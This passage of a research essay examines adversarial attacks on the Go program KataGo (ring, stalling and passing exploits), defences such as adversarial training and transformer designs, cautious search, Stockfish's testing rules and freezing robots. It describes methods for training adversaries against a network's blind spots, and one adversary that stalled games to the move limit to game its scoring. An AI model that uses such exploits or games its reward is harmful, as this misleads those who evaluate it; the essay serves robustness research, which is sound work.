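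KataGo's training worked against the attacks it covered. In February 2024, the developer added positions from two adversaries that had beaten the December 2023 network. Against the May 2024 network, one adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the other's fell from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. But Tseng and colleagues needed only 293 more GPU-days, less than 1% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network, to turn an older adversary into the one in the last row, which forms a larger, oblong ring.

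KataGo's developer explains the repeated failures in a comment on the forum post *Beyond the Board*. Fights around a ring can differ in the size of the ring, the space inside it, the safety of the group it surrounds and the number of moves each side needs to make a capture. A few examples can't cover all the combinations, and rings rarely arise in self-play. The network's knowledge of ordinary capturing races does not carry over well enough to make up for the missing examples, and an adversary needs to find only one combination that the network misjudges.

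One of the two attacks that KataGo learned to stop in early 2024 led it to give away two stones, without using a ring. A rule against repeating earlier positions then prevented the usual recapture. According to the developer, this mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than a misjudged ring. The network's predictions in these positions did not change when the developer changed the repetition rule. That rule almost never affects the best move, and similar shapes are harmless in ordinary games, so training did little to teach the network the exception.

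KataGo kept improving while it trained on attack positions. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the May 2024 network is 16 Elo stronger than the December 2023 one at 64 visits. However, nobody trained a matching network without the attack positions, and KataGo also changed its network design in that time. The steady improvement rules out a severe loss of strength, but a loss of 10 or 20 Elo could easily have gone unnoticed.

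Networks that other developers have tuned for strength provide only a rough comparison. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page lists one, FD3, which competitive users trained privately in 2024. As of April 2025, it was probably as strong as the official networks or slightly stronger in normal games, but it may have lagged behind them on fixes for blind spots. The users also trained it with a much lower learning rate, which made each training step change the network less. This alone can raise strength, so any lead may not come from having fewer fixes.

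Heavier training probably gave v9 more protection. The stalling adversary trained against v9 for 211 GPU-days and won 5% of games at 4,096 visits, while the oblong-ring adversary trained against KataGo's May 2024 network for 293 GPU-days and won 75%. But the oblong-ring adversary had a better start, because its parent had already learned to beat a KataGo network trained on attack positions.

### Changing the network's design

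Some researchers suspected that the weakness came from the network's design. At the time, KataGo used convolutional networks, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points on the board, so they might have trouble recognising that a long chain of stones loops back on itself. A comment in the forum thread *Go has been un-solved* compares this process to a game of telephone. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can compare distant points in a single layer.

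Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a 16-layer transformer through self-play. With 32,768 visits it was about as strong as the best human players, but a new adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11 × 11 board, where the whole position should have been easier to take in, so more layers alone would probably not have solved the problem.

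The transformer was weaker than KataGo with the same computation per move, but this is a poor measure of how much strength the design loses, because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, compared with 21,681 for v0. A small convolutional network that the researchers trained with the same method is a fairer comparison. It ended up slightly stronger than an intermediate transformer with five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

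The convolutional network was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the attack did not depend on the transformer design. Both kinds of network became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger in training. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower strength, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust than convolutional networks of equal strength.

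Combining the two designs has given better results. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built ResTNet, which places transformer blocks between convolutional ones, and described it in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two ten-block networks, one with three transformer blocks and one purely convolutional, on a million games between strong human players. Each then played 2,000 games against four small KataGo networks, with five seconds per move.

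| Network | Score against KataGo networks | Losses to the original adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 53.6% | 70.4% |
| ResTNet | 60.9% | 23.9% |

ResTNet's higher score against the KataGo networks corresponds to a gain of about 50 Elo, plus or minus roughly 20. Transformer blocks take longer to run, but the time limit was equal, so a user would see this gain in practice, at least for networks of this size.

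Ju and colleagues tested the attack on 24 positions in which a ring had already formed, playing each one 30 times. A network could not do well by forming fewer rings, so ResTNet must have handled the rings better. It also predicted more accurately which player would own each point at the end of the game. But 720 games from 24 positions provide less evidence than games from 720 different positions, and the adversary had trained against KataGo, with no further training against ResTNet.

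The order of the blocks also matters. In tests against small KataGo networks on a 9 × 9 board, a purely convolutional network scored 54.6% and a pure transformer scored 39.9%. A network with two transformer blocks and four convolutional ones scored 60.8% in the best order, but only 43.9% with a transformer block at the start. This may help explain why Tseng and colleagues found pure transformers weak for their size. Neither study used a mixed network trained by self-play on the full-size board, so ResTNet's gains may not carry over to the strongest programs.

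KataGo has since adopted transformers because they are stronger. In July 2026 it released its first official version that supports them, and KataGo's training site describes the new networks as "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models". The official run began switching its self-play to them in late August. Nobody appears to have published results from an adversary trained against these networks. They may have become more robust without losing strength, as ResTNet's results suggest, or they may still misjudge rings, as the earlier transformer did.

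### Later reports and experiments with robots

In August 2026 Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said on a livestream that a person can beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like a terrible player. According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, he added that this works even after giving the program a nine-stone handicap. His remarks were not based on a controlled test, so they do not show how well KataGo's newest networks resist the attack.

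Outside board games, attackers have also adapted to defences. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents wrote attacks and defences for a simulated self-driving car and a simulated walking robot over eight generations. In the fifth and sixth generations of the walking-robot experiment, the attackers began to target the new defence itself.

The walking-robot experiment also included runs with no attack or defence, runs with only a defence and runs with only an attack. Comparing the first two kinds shows how much a defence interferes with normal walking. The researchers used the attack-only runs to find attacks that fail even without a defence, and excluded these when scoring the defences. Each robot went through the eight generations only once, so another run might produce a different sequence of attacks.

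## Whether cautious play gives attackers new openings

The adversary that stalls against v9, the network from nine rounds of defensive training, exploits a cautious setting in KataGo. It passes on its first few turns. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, so if the adversary has Black and passes on the empty board, v9 could pass too and win at once. Neither side would have stones or territory, so White's compensation points would decide the game.

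A setting called conservativePass prevents this reply by stopping KataGo from assuming that its own pass will end the game, even when passing would win. The setting is on by default, and *gtp_example.cfg* recommends it for analysis and for servers that may score games differently. Tseng and colleagues report that with the setting off, the attack no longer works as Black. They add that an adversary trained with the setting off would probably have found some other ring attack.

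The setting made this attack possible, but v9 lost because it misjudged rings. The setting is a fixed rule about passing, whereas a lower confidence bound penalises uncertain values. This case shows that a safeguard can block a winning move, but not that raising the caution coefficient k would do so.

Passing too readily is also dangerous. The project website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the earlier attack that exploited this in KataGo. The adversary claimed a corner and scattered weak stones over the rest of the board. KataGo could easily have captured them, but it passed first. The adversary then passed too, and KataGo got no points for the areas where those stones remained.

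Wang and colleagues' defence lets KataGo pass only when all its legal moves lie inside territory that would stay safe even if it kept passing. An empty board has no such territory, so the rule would also forbid the pass that beats the stalling adversary. The rule stopped the passing attack and also protected KataGo from Edge, a simple hand-written attack that had won almost half its games as White against the undefended program.

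Testing an adversary with the safeguard switched off can show whether its attack depends on the safeguard. The stalling attack depends on it, at least when the adversary plays Black. The adversary that used the original ring attack trained against the passing rule but won slightly more often without it, so that attack does not depend on the rule.

Critics could claim that cautious search in general makes a program passive, makes its moves predictable, and lets an opponent drive the program away from good moves by making their values uncertain.

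### Passive play when ahead

Go programs often give away points when they are winning. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, explain this with a formula for the chance of winning:

1 / (1 + exp(−β × lead))

The lead is the expected final margin in points, and β is higher when the program is more certain of that margin. At β = 0.5, a move that turns a 2-point lead into a 3-point deficit cuts the chance of winning from 73% to 18%. A move that cuts a 20-point lead to 15 also loses five points, but it lowers the chance of winning only from 99.995% to 99.94%, a difference that a tiny error in the search can hide.

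These slack moves are not really cautious. Baudiš (2011), in *MCTS with Information Sharing*, contrasts them with the play of strong humans, who use a large lead to repair weaknesses and avoid unclear fights. Even at k = 0, a search that maximises its chance of winning may neglect the safety of its stones and enter dangerous sequences, because nearly every move looks like a win.

A lower confidence bound could make the problem worse. If two moves differ in value by 0.0005 and k = 5, a difference of 0.0001 in their uncertainties cancels the gap. The program would then tend to pick the move leading to the calmer position, even if it gives up points.

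Baudiš tested whether more ambitious play wins more games, using Pachi, then one of the strongest open-source Go programs. Pachi scored positions with semi-random playouts instead of a neural network. Baudiš used dynamic komi, which changes the compensation points inside the search to make the game look closer than it is, so a program that is ahead has to look for moves that win by more. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) describes the method as widely used in traditional programs, especially in handicap games.

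Score-based dynamic komi adjusts the komi by the average margin in the playouts. The value-based version makes the game one point harder when the estimated chance of winning is above 50%, and one point easier when it is below 45%. The table shows the results against the same program without dynamic komi.

| Method | Time per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based | 3.6 minutes | 46.0% ± 2.0 |
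| Value-based | 3.6 minutes | 54.2% ± 3.4 |
| Value-based | 10 minutes | 55.6% ± 2.2 |
| Value-based | 20 minutes | 59.4% ± 3.2 |
| Value-based | 30 minutes | 58.3% ± 3.4 |

The best result corresponds to a gain of about 66 Elo, while the score-based method lost about 28. Against a different program, GNU Go, the value-based method raised Pachi's win rate only from 27.3% to 29.0%, which is within the margin of error. Some of the gain may have come from positions where Pachi was behind, since the method makes those look closer too.

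Morandin and colleagues ran a similar test with SAI, a neural-network program for the 9 × 9 board. SAI can average its chance of winning over a range of imaginary penalties, up to the one that would make the game even. Two parameters, λ and μ, set the ends of the range, and higher values make the program play for more points. At each setting, three strong networks each played 400 games against an ordinary copy of themselves, with 1,000 visits per move. The table gives their average win rate over both colours. When the networks did not play for extra points, it was about 50%.

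| Setting | In every position | Only above a 50% chance of winning | Only above a 70% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5, μ = 0 | 42% | 48% | 47% |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 34% | 45% | 48% |
| λ = 1, μ = 0.5 | 26% | 40% | 44% |

Chasing points in every position led to many extra losses, partly because a program that is behind then overestimates its chances, but chasing them only when clearly ahead led to few. With λ = 1, μ = 0 and the 70% threshold, the average winning margin rose from 11.1 to 14.5 points as Black and from 8.9 to 15.3 as White. Against a much weaker network, the 50% threshold raised the margin from 17.4 to 34.7 points as Black and from 7.5 to 23.5 as White, while the win rate fell from about 97% to 96%.

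The same weak network also played as Black against Leela Zero, which only maximises its chance of winning. Leela Zero won all 200 games, while SAI with λ = 1 and μ = 0 won 194 of 200. Two strong amateurs reviewed 20 wins by each program without knowing which had played. They put the average margin at 6.3 points for Leela Zero and 16.0 for SAI, and found no inferior moves by the winner in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's. Leela Zero gave away more points but still won more games, though the programs also used different networks.

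A modern program therefore seems to lose few games to ordinary opponents by wasting points. A larger lead could still make up for a mistake elsewhere on the board, but only a very large lead would make up for the capture of a whole ring. KataGo already rewards points as well as wins, with weights of 0.10 and 0.30 on two score terms and 1.0 on winning, and it still lost to the ring attack.

### Passive play when behind

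Caution is more likely to cause passive play in losing positions. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, describes a choice between two moves. One leads to a simple endgame and an almost certain loss by about 4 points. The other starts a complicated fight that loses by 20 points on average but gives a slim chance of winning. A program that maximises its chance of winning picks the fight.

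A lower confidence bound can make a losing program choose a quiet move over a fight with a higher estimated value. Suppose the quiet move has an estimated value of 0.01 with an uncertainty of 0.001, and the fight has a value of 0.08 with an uncertainty of 0.03. If the program subtracts k = 5 times the uncertainty from each value, the bounds are 0.005 and −0.07, so it plays the quiet move and almost certainly loses. An attacker would then need only a small, safe lead. A designer could reduce this risk by lowering k when the program is behind.

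However, patience sometimes helps a program that is behind. Morandin and colleagues had three strong networks play White against a weak one, which started with two stones on the board and gave White 6.5 compensation points. Two of the three won less than 5% of their games, but their win rates rose to 12.0% and 22.5% when the search treated the game as closer than it was. The third network did not improve, and the results in less extreme positions were inconsistent. Waiting for a weaker opponent to make mistakes can apparently work better than a desperate gamble.

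### Predictable replies

An adversary plans several moves ahead, so it benefits from predicting its victim's replies. Wang and colleagues' adversaries do this in one of two ways. The faster version of their search draws replies from the victim's policy, as if the victim did no search. The exact version runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits.

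Using the passing attack against KataGo with 8 visits, the adversary won 88% of games with exact prediction and 15% with a version that needed less compute.

The ring attack depends much less on accurate predictions. The search that used less compute did so well against victims with up to 128 visits that exact prediction brought no improvement. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. It had never trained against either, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs.

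A person can carry out the attack without access to the network. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won when the bot started with nine extra stones, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. An attack that works against so many different replies is hard to stop by making individual moves less predictable.

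Caution does not necessarily make a program more predictable. Always choosing the highest lower bound is no more deterministic than always choosing the highest average. A large k favours heavily searched moves, which the policy usually favours too, so an adversary that queries the policy may guess the program's moves more often. But many programs without a lower bound play the most-visited move, which is at least as easy to guess. Very strong caution can even make play less predictable, as in kriegspiel, where paranoid search became almost random.

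### What randomising moves costs and protects

KataGo's moves are already slightly random. A setting called temperature (T) controls how often it plays a move other than its first choice. The probability of a move is usually proportional to its visit count raised to the power 1/T. KataGo starts a game at T = 0.5 and gradually lowers it to 0.1. If two moves have 1,000 and 800 visits, KataGo plays the second about 39% of the time at T = 0.5 and about 10% at T = 0.1. If the second has only 500 visits, KataGo almost never plays it at T = 0.1.

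In later training runs, Tseng and colleagues gave their victims the same temperatures they used for evaluation. Their adversaries therefore succeeded against programs that already played somewhat randomly. More randomness might have made the attacks harder, but it would also have weakened the victims.

Suppose a program plays its second choice on 10% of its moves, and each of those moves lowers its chance of winning by an average of 0.005. Over 100 moves, the total loss is about 0.05, or roughly 35 Elo against an otherwise equal program that always plays its first choice. Randomising only between equally good moves would avoid this loss, but many positions have only one best move.

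Random play helps most against an opponent who repeats a memorised winning line. If the line requires ten particular replies and the program plays each one 90% of the time, the line works in only about 35% of games. An opponent who plans again after every move loses much less, because they can adjust to a different reply. Random play is far less important in Go than in rock-paper-scissors, because a Go player who has found a winning move can play it every time, while a rock-paper-scissors player loses whenever the opponent predicts their throw.

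KataGo has an optional setting that penalises moves it has played in earlier games. According to the settings file, a penalty of 0.004 per matching move is fairly large and may cause some strange or bad early moves. On KataGo's scale, where a loss counts as −1 and a win as 1, this equals only 0.2 percentage points of winning chance, but the penalties can add up when many earlier games began the same way.

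### Steering a program with uncertainty

An opponent could also try to make a good move look too risky. The invented example below shows how this might work against a program that uses a lower confidence bound with k = 5. Move B is better than move A, but the opponent has prepared a fight that will break out if the program plays B. The fight leaves B's average value unchanged but doubles the standard deviation of the scores, because some of the lines beneath B now look like clear wins and others like clear losses.

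| Move | Visits | Average Q | Standard deviation of scores | σ | Q − 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,600 | 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.535 |
| B without the fight | 400 | 0.62 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.570 |
| B with the fight | 400 | 0.62 | 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.520 |

The fight makes the program switch from B to A and give up 0.06 in winning chance, although neither average has changed. The program would need k above 12 to reject B without the fight, but any k above 4 is enough with it. A larger k therefore makes this kind of steering easier.

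More search can undo the effect when σ depends on visits. If both moves had four times as many visits, the lower bounds would be about 0.548 for A and, with the fight, 0.570 for B, so the program would play B again. KataGo also searches more widely in volatile positions, which should help it resolve such fights. A program that always plays the most-visited move would have chosen A from the start, so in this example choosing by the lower bound is no worse than that common alternative.

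To catch a repeated mistake such as the ring, σ must include the evaluator's own error. This increases the risk, because extra visits do not necessarily reduce that error. An adversary could then look for moves that raise the predicted error around good replies.

Tseng and colleagues' atari adversary shows how a threat can provoke a harmful defensive move. It leads v9 to build a large ring that includes several bamboo joints, a shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. The connection is normally strong because if the opponent plays on one of the two points between the pairs, the player can connect on the other. The adversary eventually threatens to split one of the joints, v9 protects it, and the adversary then captures the entire ring. v9 should have captured one of the adversary's exposed stones instead.

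v9 made that mistake because it did not detect the danger to the ring, not because of an uncertainty penalty. The case shows that an adversary can learn to make a natural defensive move fatal, but not whether it could do so by manipulating uncertainty estimates.

### A test with caution switched on and off

Tseng and colleagues' training runs provide some indirect evidence. Their early adversaries trained against victims with the lower bound off, as in KataGo's own training, and did better in training than in evaluation, where the bound was on. When the researchers turned the bound on in training during the fourth round of attacks, the adversary's training win rate fell, presumably because the victim was playing better.

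The lower bound seems to have made the victim harder to beat, at least at first. It did not stop adversaries that later trained with the lower bound on, such as a9, which won most of its games against v9 at 4,096 visits. These runs cannot isolate the effect of caution, because the researchers changed the lower bound setting partway through some of them and often changed other settings too. In the run against KataGo's December 2023 network, they closed the gap between training and evaluation by turning on both the lower bound and the optimistic policy.

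A direct test would use one frozen network and vary only k, for example over 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. At k = 0, the program should play the move with the highest average among those with enough visits. Switching off KataGo's rule instead would make it choose by number of visits, which changes more than the amount of caution. The researchers would also need to repeat the test with an uncertainty estimate that includes the evaluator's error.

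Each value of k would need several new adversaries, all trained with the same computing budget and from the same set of starting networks. Training results vary too much to rely on one adversary per value, and some of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries seem to have become stuck on weak attacks. Training three adversaries for each of five values, at 300 GPU-days per adversary, would take 4,500 GPU-days, slightly less than Tseng and colleagues used for the adversaries in their nine rounds.

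The victim's settings should be the same in training and evaluation. The researchers would also have to prevent the adversary from winning by stalling. One adversary trained by Tseng and colleagues learned to prolong games with repeated captures until they reached the move limit, when the training program scored the unfinished board. At one stage, 59% of games ended this way. Counting such games as losses cut the share to 22%, and a harsher penalty cut it to zero.

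After training, every adversary should play at least 1,000 games against the program at every value of k. If an adversary trained at k = 5 wins at that setting but fails at k = 0, its attack depends on caution. If it wins at both, the evaluator's mistakes are probably enough for the attack to work. If new adversaries with the same training budget win less often as k rises, caution is making the program harder to exploit.

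To test predictability, the researchers could repeat the comparison at several temperatures with two models of the victim: the exact one, which takes k into account when predicting replies, and the simpler one, which uses only the network's policy. To test steering, they could record how often the program rejects the move with the highest average because of its uncertainty, and use a much deeper search to check whether that move was better. If adversaries cause more of these mistaken rejections than ordinary opponents do, they are probably exploiting the penalty.

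The program would also have to play ordinary opponents at each value of k. It would need about 38,000 games in total to have a good chance of detecting a 10 Elo loss, relative to k = 0, at each of four cautious settings.

A pilot on a 9 × 9 board would need much less computing power. Morandin and colleagues trained SAI to a professional level on two PCs with entry-level graphics processors. However, a small board leaves less room for large rings, so a failed attack there would be weak evidence about the full-size game.

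## What makers of chess and Go programs have kept

The developers of Stockfish, the leading chess program, routinely test one small change over tens of thousands of games before deciding whether to keep it. Their testing rules are public, and so are the release notes for the Go program KataGo. These records show which safeguards developers keep when they judge changes mainly by playing strength.

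### How Stockfish accepts a change

Anyone can propose a change to Stockfish. Fishtest, the project's testing system, then plays the changed version against the current one on volunteers' computers. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, the guide for contributors, the first test gives each side 10 seconds for the game plus 0.1 seconds per move. A change that passes gets a second test at 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. If it passes again, the maintainers review it and may still reject a complicated change that brings little benefit.

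Fishtest decides when to stop playing games by using a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible values for the strength gained. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives these values as 0 and 2 Elo for Stockfish's short test and 0.5 and 2.5 Elo for the long one. Testing stops once the results so far are 19 times as probable under one value as under the other. The change passes if the results favor the higher value and fails if they favor the lower one. If the true gain equals one of the two values, the test gives the wrong verdict about 5% of the time.

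Tests take longest when the true gain lies between the two values. In *SPRT questions*, Blass quotes an older test that was still undecided after 233,707 games. The new version had won 38,339 and lost 37,483, a lead of about 1.3 Elo.

For a test with lower value a and upper value b, a change with a true effect of x passes with a probability of about

1 / (1 + 19^h), where h = (a + b − 2x) / (b − a)

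Changes that simplify the code must pass a looser, non-regression test, with values of −1.75 and 0.25 Elo. Bug fixes can use it too, but only if the developers discuss and approve this first. The guide's reason is that contributors might otherwise make the looser test their "preferred toy".

### A repair that costs 2 Elo

Suppose a contributor adds a check that stops Stockfish from misjudging a rare kind of position, but running it at every position slows the program by 1%. By the estimates in Stockfish's *Useful data*, that slowdown would lower its strength by about 2.1 Elo in the short test and 1.4 in the long one.

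The next table applies the formula to changes that have the same effect in both tests.

| True effect (Elo) | Chance of passing both standard tests | Chance of passing both non-regression tests |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 77% | 99.9% |
| 0 | 0.06% | 81% |
| −1 | 2 in a million | 10% |
| −2 | 5 in a billion | 0.06% |

The repair would almost certainly fail the first standard test, after about 59,000 games on average. Four short games take one processor core about two minutes, according to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, so the whole test would take one core about 20 days. Getting the repair approved as a bug fix would not help much, because a loss of 2 Elo is more than even the non-regression test allows.

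These figures make the repair look slightly better than it is. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the tests use normalized Elo, which accounts for how much results vary. Draws reduce that variation, so when they are common, a loss of 2 ordinary Elo is a loss of more than 2 normalized Elo.

To make up for the lost speed, the repair would have to turn a loss into a win in about one game in 350. If the blind spot decides one game in 100,000, fixing it gains less than 0.01 Elo. The opponent in these tests is the current version of Stockfish, which does not look for positions that the new version misjudges. It has the same blind spot, so it may not exploit such a position when one arises.

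A contributor cannot make up for the repair's lost playing strength by combining it with an unrelated improvement. According to the guide, each test should contain one idea. Contributors may combine two changes that narrowly failed, but only if both are trivial, such as new values for existing constants. If the repair works better in longer games, the contributor may be able to test it at 180 seconds plus 1.8 seconds per move, but it still must not lose strength at that speed.

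The rules also make a safeguard with no measurable effect on strength much easier to remove than to add. As a new feature, it has a 0.06% chance of passing the standard tests, while a later proposal to delete it as a simplification has an 81% chance of passing the looser ones. Maintainers who consider the safeguard important can still keep it by approving it as a bug fix or refusing to delete it.

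### Null-move pruning

Null-move pruning is a shortcut that makes chess programs stronger but gives them a known blind spot, and developers have used it for decades. Before searching the moves in a position, the program skips the turn of the player to move, which the rules of chess forbid, and searches the opponent's replies to a reduced depth. If the player who passed is still doing so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the program assumes that a real move would be at least as good and stops searching there. If each extra level of depth doubles the work, a search four levels shallower takes a sixteenth of the time. The program can use the saved time to search other lines more deeply.

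The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse. In one well-known endgame, each king defends its own pawn and attacks the other one, and neither pawn can move. The player to move must abandon their pawn and loses. If the program's search lets it pass, the opponent must abandon their pawn instead, so the program evaluates a lost position as won.

Stockfish uses two safeguards to reduce errors from zugzwang. It does not use the shortcut when the player to move has only a king and pawns, because zugzwang is most common in such endings. In deep searches, it also verifies the result with a second search that restricts the shortcut. Stockfish can still miss some zugzwangs with other pieces on the board, but without the shortcut it would search much less deeply in every game.

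The check for remaining pieces takes almost no time, and pawn endings are common enough for ordinary opponents to punish mistakes in them. By contrast, ordinary opponents almost never set up the ring attack on KataGo, and detecting the danger may require extra training or a second network that estimates the evaluator's error.

### Versions built for hard positions

Stockfish's code is open, so developers can put rejected ideas into a separate version, called a fork. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Crystal* describes one that Joseph Ellis first released in August 2019 to solve difficult positions better. Crystal can detect some fortresses, which are defensive set-ups that the stronger side cannot break despite having more pieces. An ordinary program may report a large advantage in such a position however long it searches. Crystal also corrects some rare mistakes that occur when Stockfish discards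 moves too early.

When jhellis3 (2020) announced a new version of Crystal in the forum thread *Crystal Update*, another user called the program "absolutely a necessary tool" for finding the truth about a position. An analyst who wants to know whether an ending is a draw may gladly accept a weaker program if it answers that question correctly. ShashChess, another fork of Stockfish, aims to improve both general strength and play in particular types of position, so its developers regard these goals as compatible.

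Crystal shows that some users want safeguards such as fortress detection, but no published match appears to isolate how much playing strength Crystal loses through it. An ordinary match between Crystal and Stockfish would not settle this, because the two may differ in many other ways, including how recent their shared code is. A fair test would take two copies of the same version of Crystal, one with the detection code switched off, and compare their playing strength and their answers on a set of known fortresses.

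### What rating lists and tournaments reward

Rating lists and tournaments measure how well programs score against each other, so an attack that none of the entrants uses has no effect on the results. Even if one game in 1,000 were against an adversary that always won, a program that otherwise scored 50% would lose only about 0.35 Elo, which is much less than the margin of error on most ratings.

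KataGo's ratings have the same limitation. By April 2026, KataGo's training run had produced nearly two million rating games, all between its own networks. According to the training site, ratings based only on such games may be slightly too high. A network could gain rating while remaining just as vulnerable to the ring attack if the other networks never play it.

Testers' rules also affect which programs get a rating. In *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026), a chess forum thread, a developer whose program used Stockfish's networks asked for a place on CCRL, a rating list for chess programs, and was told the program would have to use its own networks. This requirement helps testers avoid rating near-copies of Stockfish, but a developer who adds a safeguard to Stockfish and keeps its network could struggle to get an independent rating.

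According to its release announcement, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo over version 17 and still dominated computer tournaments. Losing 2 Elo would have reduced that gain by about 4% and probably would not have changed its place in those tournaments, so its developers could accept an occasional fix that slightly weakens play. They still have a good reason to reject small losses, since 20 changes that each lose 2 Elo would erase most of the gain from a new version. But this rule can lead them to reject a safeguard even when leaving it out brings no competitive advantage.

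### Caution that became standard in KataGo

KataGo shows that developers will keep cautious features when they improve play. Its lower-bound rule for choosing moves and its reduced weight for uncertain scores both make it stronger and are on by default. The developer has also adopted several safeguards against particular weaknesses without publishing a strength gain for them.

In February 2023, KataGo's *Various bugfixes for search and training* described a problem with passing in positions that the network badly misjudges but the search can normally correct. If the search tried passing, an unlikely move, the opponent might pass in reply, which could delay or prevent the correction. The developer added a workaround, described in the notes as a "crude hack", to reduce the problem. It is on by default when KataGo plays or analyses games and off elsewhere.

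KataGo gained a second setting in April 2025, according to the release history that begins with *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026). When a pass would end the game, the setting makes KataGo search both passing and other moves properly, if the search has enough visits. Like the first, it is on by default for play and analysis. Two months later, the developer fixed a search bug that some of the passing options had introduced, so even safeguards that barely reduce playing strength can add faults to the code.

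According to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, the program's developer also trained a special network for 9 × 9 boards on games that began from many kinds of position, including some that people had identified as blind spots. In some fast tests, the network was up to 200 Elo stronger on that board than the main networks. Most of the gain probably came from months of specialised training rather than from the blind-spot positions, but including them did not prevent a large improvement. The developer warns that the new network probably has different blind spots.

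After the ring attack became public, KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to a tiny share of the program's training games. Tseng and colleagues used a much larger share in their experiment, writing that they were "more willing to take a hit in average-case capabilities than KataGo's developer".

That remark describes a difference in priorities, but not how much strength the developer would accept losing. The share may be small partly because hand-picked positions are efficient, and not only to protect ordinary strength.

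### KataGo's defences in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, KataGo gained an experimental feature that stores evaluations and can help with blind spots during analysis. If a user steps forward through a variation until KataGo finds a strong move it had missed, then steps back to an earlier position, the search is now far more likely to find that move. The feature is off by default. It would help little in a game against an adversary, because KataGo would usually detect the danger only after playing the losing move.

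The same release stopped KataGo from applying its correction for recurring errors to positions that follow a pass. Such positions have no distinctive local pattern, so the program could confuse unrelated ones.

The notes for KataGo's May 2026 release mainly cover bug fixes, support for Apple computers and tools for training transformers, and they list no new defence against attacks. The program's defences therefore remained its safeguards around passing and whatever its networks had learned from attack positions.

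### What volunteer projects can show about companies

Volunteers supply the computing power for both Stockfish and KataGo, and neither project needs to sell its program. Stockfish's rules therefore show that developers can exclude safeguards that weaken play even without pressure to make a profit. KataGo's developers added a defence after a public attack, even though this does not improve a program's place on rating lists.

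Companies already use and support this work. According to KataGo's training site, a contributor sponsored by the company ZhiziGo produced a strong network in March 2026, mainly from KataGo's public data. AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, announced in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that it had switched to KataGo's strongest transformer network about a week after the network's release. It promised stronger analysis at nearly the same speed and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Its customers would benefit from these improvements in ordinary games, whereas few are likely to meet an adversary.

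Companies also face pressures that these volunteers do not. A rare failure in a board game usually loses one game, but a company's customer may demand protection against such failures, or the company may fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Either could justify a loss of average performance. But a company that hides its program from attackers may feel less need for a defence, while anyone can download KataGo and train against it.

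Outsiders can also learn less from a company's choices. A researcher could search Fishtest's public results for repairs that failed, check what each was meant to fix and measure how much it weakened play. Companies rarely publish the safeguards they tried and rejected, so a safeguard may be missing because it weakened play too much, because it did not work or because nobody proposed it.

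## Competitive pressure on cautious planning in cars and AI products

Makers of self-driving cars and AI chatbots sell to people who notice when caution makes a product slow or unhelpful. Most customers are not trying to defeat the product, but some take advantage of its caution.

### Robots that stop

A cautious planner can fail by not moving. Pruc, Zilberstein and Biswas (2022), in *Dense Crowd Flow-Informed Path Planning*, describe the freezing robot problem, in which a robot facing a crowd classifies every path forward as unsafe and stops. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause drew attention to the problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. According to *Frozone* (2020), the robot may also move back and forth indefinitely.

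Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the middle of a corridor 6 metres wide and can walk at 1.5 metres per second in any direction. Two seconds from now, the pedestrian could be anywhere across the corridor's width, so a planner that allows for every possible movement finds no free path. If it allows for at most half a metre of movement, it finds a gap of about 2.5 metres on each side.

Better predictions shrink the area that a robot has to avoid, but *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone else is going. In a dense crowd, there may be no open path until people make room, so the planner also needs a model of how people cooperate. Pruc and colleagues took a related approach and had their robot move with the flow of the crowd. In simulation and in tests on real robots, this method reached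 the goal sooner and produced more considerate behavior than a conventional planner.

The paranoid kriegspiel player had a similar problem, but a game program has to move, so it plays badly instead of freezing. Worst-case assumptions are also much more accurate in Go, where the opponent has no reason to cooperate, than in a corridor full of people who want to avoid collisions.

### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

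*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) argues that pedestrians will exploit cars that always yield. It treats a crosswalk as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and a collision is the worst result for both. Pedestrians usually give way to human drivers, even when the pedestrian has the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted.

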